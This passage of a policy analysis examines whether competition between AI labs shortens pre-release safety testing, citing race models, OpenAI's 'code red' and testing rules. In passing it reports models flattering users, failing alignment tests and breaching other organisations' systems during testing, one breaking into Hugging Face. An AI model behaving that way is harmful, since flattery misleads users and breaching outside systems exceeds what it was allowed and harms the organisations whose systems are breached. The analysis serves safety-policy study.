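But a model can keep roughly the same abilities and still behave worse, as the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did. The flattery in GPT-4o also came from an update to a model already on sale, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed its alignment tests although its predecessor had passed. A lab can reasonably reuse earlier results on a model's abilities, as OpenAI did with Luna, but it needs to test refusals and honesty again each time. Anthropic describes a new set of evaluations for Fable 5.1, an update to Fable 5, before its release.

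The shorter testing times probably have more than one cause. OpenAI has automated much of its own testing and reuses some earlier results, which can shorten the work without making it worse. Outside testers have gained less from this because they often start with an unfamiliar model and can't begin until the lab gives them access.

### What OpenAI and former staff say about time

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. Its releases have been further apart since April, which fits that claim. eWeek reported that in August OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards.

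Delaying a release doesn't necessarily give outside testers more time. The Next Web reports that OpenAI delayed Astra earlier in the year because of its cybersecurity abilities, and Apollo still had only three days to test it. OpenAI seems to have used much of the extra time to secure its own systems and build new monitoring, both necessary for a model with those abilities.

Digital Market Reports reported in October 2026 that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI tested its models, so his criticism deserves weight, but it is broader than a complaint about how many days testing gets.

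OpenAI also wants to move more of the checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that labs should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If labs do this, the testing window before release could become even shorter while total testing grows. Outside testers would then see a smaller share of the testing, unless labs also gave them access during training.

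## Whether competition for customers is what shortens testing

Outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, but a lab can have many reasons for giving them so little time. One possible reason is that it expects business customers to leave for a rival's newer model. For this to have shortened the testing of a particular model, the lab must have feared losing business customers in particular, released the model earlier than it would have without the rival, and cut safety testing to do so.

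The best evidence that competition for customers shortens testing would be an internal document in which managers weigh another week of tests against lost contracts. If a lab releases a model earlier than planned after a rival's launch, that is weaker evidence, because the lab may have cut time from marketing or product design instead of testing.

Release timing alone is weak evidence that competition shortens testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same day, and OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI had probably already chosen that date, even though the release looks like a reaction to Fable 5.1, because two days is too short to prepare a launch of that size.

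### OpenAI's "code red"

The strongest case began when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

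Sun (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI moved the release forward to 9 December from later in the month. Even if the original date was the last day of the month, OpenAI gained no more than 20 days. In *When Speed Beats Perfection*, a commentary on the launch, Garner (2025) adds that some employees reportedly wanted more time and that managers overruled them. Garner doesn't say whether the employees wanted the time for safety tests.

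Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had determined the release date. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but that the model had been in the works for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Both accounts could be true, since a lab can spend months on a model and still release it two weeks early.

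Harvey, Box, Zoom and other companies had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, which Kahn takes to mean that OpenAI finished the model before Altman's memo. If so, OpenAI's safety staff could also have had several weeks with it. GPT-5.1 came out less than a month before GPT-5.2, so OpenAI must have been preparing both models at the same time.

These reports don't show that OpenAI cut any safety tests. Its system card described the safety approach as largely the same as for the two previous models, and Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. But the same tests can take more or less time, and neither statement gives dates.

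The memo was mainly about consumers. Altman called it a critical time for ChatGPT, and PPC Land lists the projects he postponed as advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, none of which was mainly a business product. Business customers were a concern too. Fortune (2025) links the code red to rivals' progress with them, and OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 with its scores on professional work. The companies that tried the model early were also the kind of customers Anthropic had been winning.

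OpenAI's "code red" was less exceptional than the term suggests. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that it had declared code reds before to make staff concentrate on one goal. The episode is fairly good evidence that a rival's model can change a lab's priorities and probably its release date, but poor evidence that competition for business customers reduced GPT-5.2's safety testing.

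### A race with one winner

The theory that rivalry makes AI developers careless is older than the market for frontier models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

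A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

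s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is 1 or more. More teams, or more to lose by coming second, therefore mean less safety. This table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

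The race becomes more dangerous when every team can see the others' capabilities, because the leader then gives up just enough safety to stop the second team from overtaking it. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so it is less cautious when its lead is narrow.

The last column is the closest match to today's market, because labs can see each other's benchmark scores and the best AI models are often only a point or two apart. But the theoretical model has a single race with a single winner, while real labs lose and regain first place within weeks and many businesses pay more than one of them.

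A lab that comes second for a few weeks keeps most of its income, so e is small in this model. If coming second is worth 95% as much as winning, e is 0.05. With three teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster then falls from 53% to about 7%.

Lab leaders may not see it that way. If they think one of the next few models will speed up research so much that rivals can never catch up, they are in something close to the original race, with a high e. But the prize would then be a permanent technical lead, and they would hurry even if no customer ever changed supplier.

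### Races that a lab can pause

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms with no single finish line. Each firm can speed up, pause or resume at any time, and a firm that falls behind can catch up. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

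A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. β therefore covers customers lost to a better model. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep up a lasting joint slowdown.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
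- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, but holding back is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If β is close to zero, so that a firm loses almost nothing when its rival improves, both cutoffs are about 1. Such a firm would still race at a risk of 0.7, because a better model earns it more from its own customers. At β = 1 and the same risk, each firm earns less if both race than if both hold back, so they could agree to hold back. In this model, firms can therefore race even without the fear of losing customers.

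Rivalry does make it harder for one firm to slow down alone. In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, both firms would prefer to hold back. If a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that always races, its payoff is 0.3396, which is 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that holding back is harder when firms hide new models until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

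Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives competition a bigger role. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs cross this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power to put into research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

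Labs in this model race partly to win commercial leadership and partly because each bears only some of the risk it creates. The commercial contest's share of the gap between the two probabilities depends on which cause is removed first. Its share is more than 90% if the contest is removed first, and 65% when averaged over both orders.

However, Gan chose the strength of the contest so that competing labs would put half their computing power into research, rather than estimating it from data. The labs' objective in the model also excludes income from customers during the race. The model therefore shows how a large future prize could speed up development, but not how current business customers affect testing schedules.

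The experimental evidence is also indirect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs of people played a race game. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback. Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

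Players reacted more to their opponents. After an opponent's unsafe move, the odds that a player would also choose one were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers had not registered either hypothesis in advance. Every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would play without a rival.

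### Other reasons to hurry

Rivalry with China is one alternative explanation for shorter testing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time to work on alignment and divert money and staff from safety research. Such a race could shorten testing even if every American company kept its current AI supplier.

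An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 is a clearer case of competition cutting testing time than the code red, though the competition was between countries. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages labs to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. According to Newsday, Trump had postponed the signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Neither article explains why the period became shorter.

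Investors also reward a lab for having the best model. PPC Land reports that Gemini 3 sharply raised the stock price of Google's parent company, long before new contracts could have added much revenue. This motive is hard to separate from competition for customers, because investors value a lab partly on the customers they expect it to win.

Prestige probably contributed to the code red. The Verge reported that OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.2 early to close the gap with a model that had topped the leaderboards.

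Competition for staff can lengthen testing, because a lab that rushes its tests may lose some of the people it needs to build the next model. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that Altman raised the possibility of slowing down after researchers, including OpenAI's own scientists, warned about safety.

Labs also want to use each new model in their own research. They can do so before selling it, so this motive mainly puts pressure on the tests that come before internal use. If this motive were the strongest one, labs would shorten those tests but could take their time with the ones before sale.

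OpenAI's behavior in August 2026 doesn't fit that pattern well. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) says that it also paused two weeks of training meant for products, and that many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity stopped until they could meet stricter security standards.

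According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt its competitive position. That supports the idea that labs feel pressure from rivals, but OpenAI paused anyway. It paused after its model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the pause is weaker evidence of what a lab would do without an accident.

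### What buyers check

Customers could also push a lab to test for longer. In Menlo's 2024 survey, 46% of enterprises named security and safety as a reason to change models. More recent evidence suggests they mostly mean the safety of their own business. The managers in Morning Consult's poll cared about data handling and legal compliance, and Verint's checks on its candidate models covered similar concerns. None of these checks would show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

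This gives labs a good commercial reason to run some safety tests and much less reason to run others. A bank benefits directly from alignment tests and from tests of whether attackers can manipulate its customer service chatbot. But if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack on somebody else, the bank loses nothing, so it is unlikely to pay more for a model that prevents this.

Complaints about Fable 5's data retention rules suggest that some customers avoid safeguards. Another month of testing before release wouldn't have resolved those complaints.

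By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had breached other organizations' systems during testing (Nolan, 2026). Yet OpenAI's adoption share on Ramp held steady in August and rose in September. This is limited evidence that customers don't punish safety failures, because the victims weren't customers who had bought the models, and a customer who wanted to leave in protest would have found that OpenAI's main rival had the same problem. A leak of customers' own data from a single lab would be a much better test.

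Lawsuits may affect safety testing more than lost contracts do. Kahn reports that on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide, and that the company already faced several others over suicides. At the launch, Simo pointed to improvements in how the model handled self-harm and emotional reliance. The lawsuits concern people using a chatbot, so consumers may have done more than businesses to push OpenAI to test for these problems.

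### Rules that could protect testing time

A lab's own safety framework can require certain tests before release, even if customers want the model sooner. But OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its framework's requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain "more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out the clause allowing adjustments.

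The clause is based on the reasoning that one lab's caution achieves less once an equally dangerous model is already on sale, rather than on any concern about losing customers. But the lab itself would decide whether the conditions apply, and commercial pressure could make it too quick to decide that they do. Anthropic's approach seems similar, if Mowshowitz is right that the company will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

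OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios. In May it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices match California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves practices that go beyond the law to the older framework. A rival's behavior might therefore persuade OpenAI to relax its voluntary safeguards, but that wouldn't excuse breaking the law.

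A staged release can ease the pressure to launch quickly. A lab can sell a model to a small group of approved customers while it continues testing before the wider launch, which gives those customers less reason to leave. But they are using a less tested model, and the lab has to be willing to stop the release if later tests go badly. Staging doesn't work for open-weight models because the lab can't control who uses a model after the first download.

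Government testing gives outsiders access that doesn't depend on a lab's goodwill toward a particular tester. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes agreements from May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test models before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed.

The June executive order, with its 30 days, comes closest to setting a testing period. That is longer than the 22 days SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, and is 43% of the average time between OpenAI's recent flagship releases. Under the 90 days in earlier drafts, OpenAI would have had to hand over each flagship about three weeks before releasing the previous one. But participation is voluntary, and Newsday describes the government's review as lasting up to a month, so the 30 days are not a minimum.

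The details of the review are also secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the testing framework. Nolan cites critics who worry that the unpublished rules could give some labs a head start. If the government reviewed one lab's model in a week and took a month to review a rival's, the review would affect which lab reached customers first.

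In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan argues that labs therefore gain as much from going faster as before.

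Three states have passed laws on frontier models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that the California and New York laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these duties sets a minimum number of days for testing a model.

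| Rule | Binding? | Time it sets | Minimum testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety framework | Voluntary | None | None |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | Government access up to 30 days before release | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary, no penalties | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | None |
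| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes, from the start of 2027 | Annual audits from 2028 | None |

The deadlines in the California and New York laws start only after something has gone wrong. An auditor in Illinois could find that a lab had skipped a test it promised in its framework, but that might be months after the release. The laws may still lengthen testing indirectly, since a lab that publishes a list of tests will find it harder to drop one quietly. But the lab writes the list and can choose tests that take only a few days.

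A minimum waiting period for every lab would do more to separate testing from competition. If all the leading labs had to wait 30 days between giving testers a near-final model and releasing it, customers couldn't get a newer model by choosing a less careful supplier. In the formula for the cost of a delay, the weekly income lost to rivals would be close to zero. The labs could still compete by finishing their models sooner.

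Labs might struggle to arrange this among themselves. Free Press Journal notes that an industry-wide agreement to slow down could face antitrust challenges, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed shared safety standards instead. Labs would have to show that their safeguards work before going past agreed levels of capability, but OpenAI hasn't said what the first level should be.

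A 30-day waiting period that applied only in the United States would give Chinese labs a chance to catch up, though 30 days is only about a quarter of closed models' lead over open ones.
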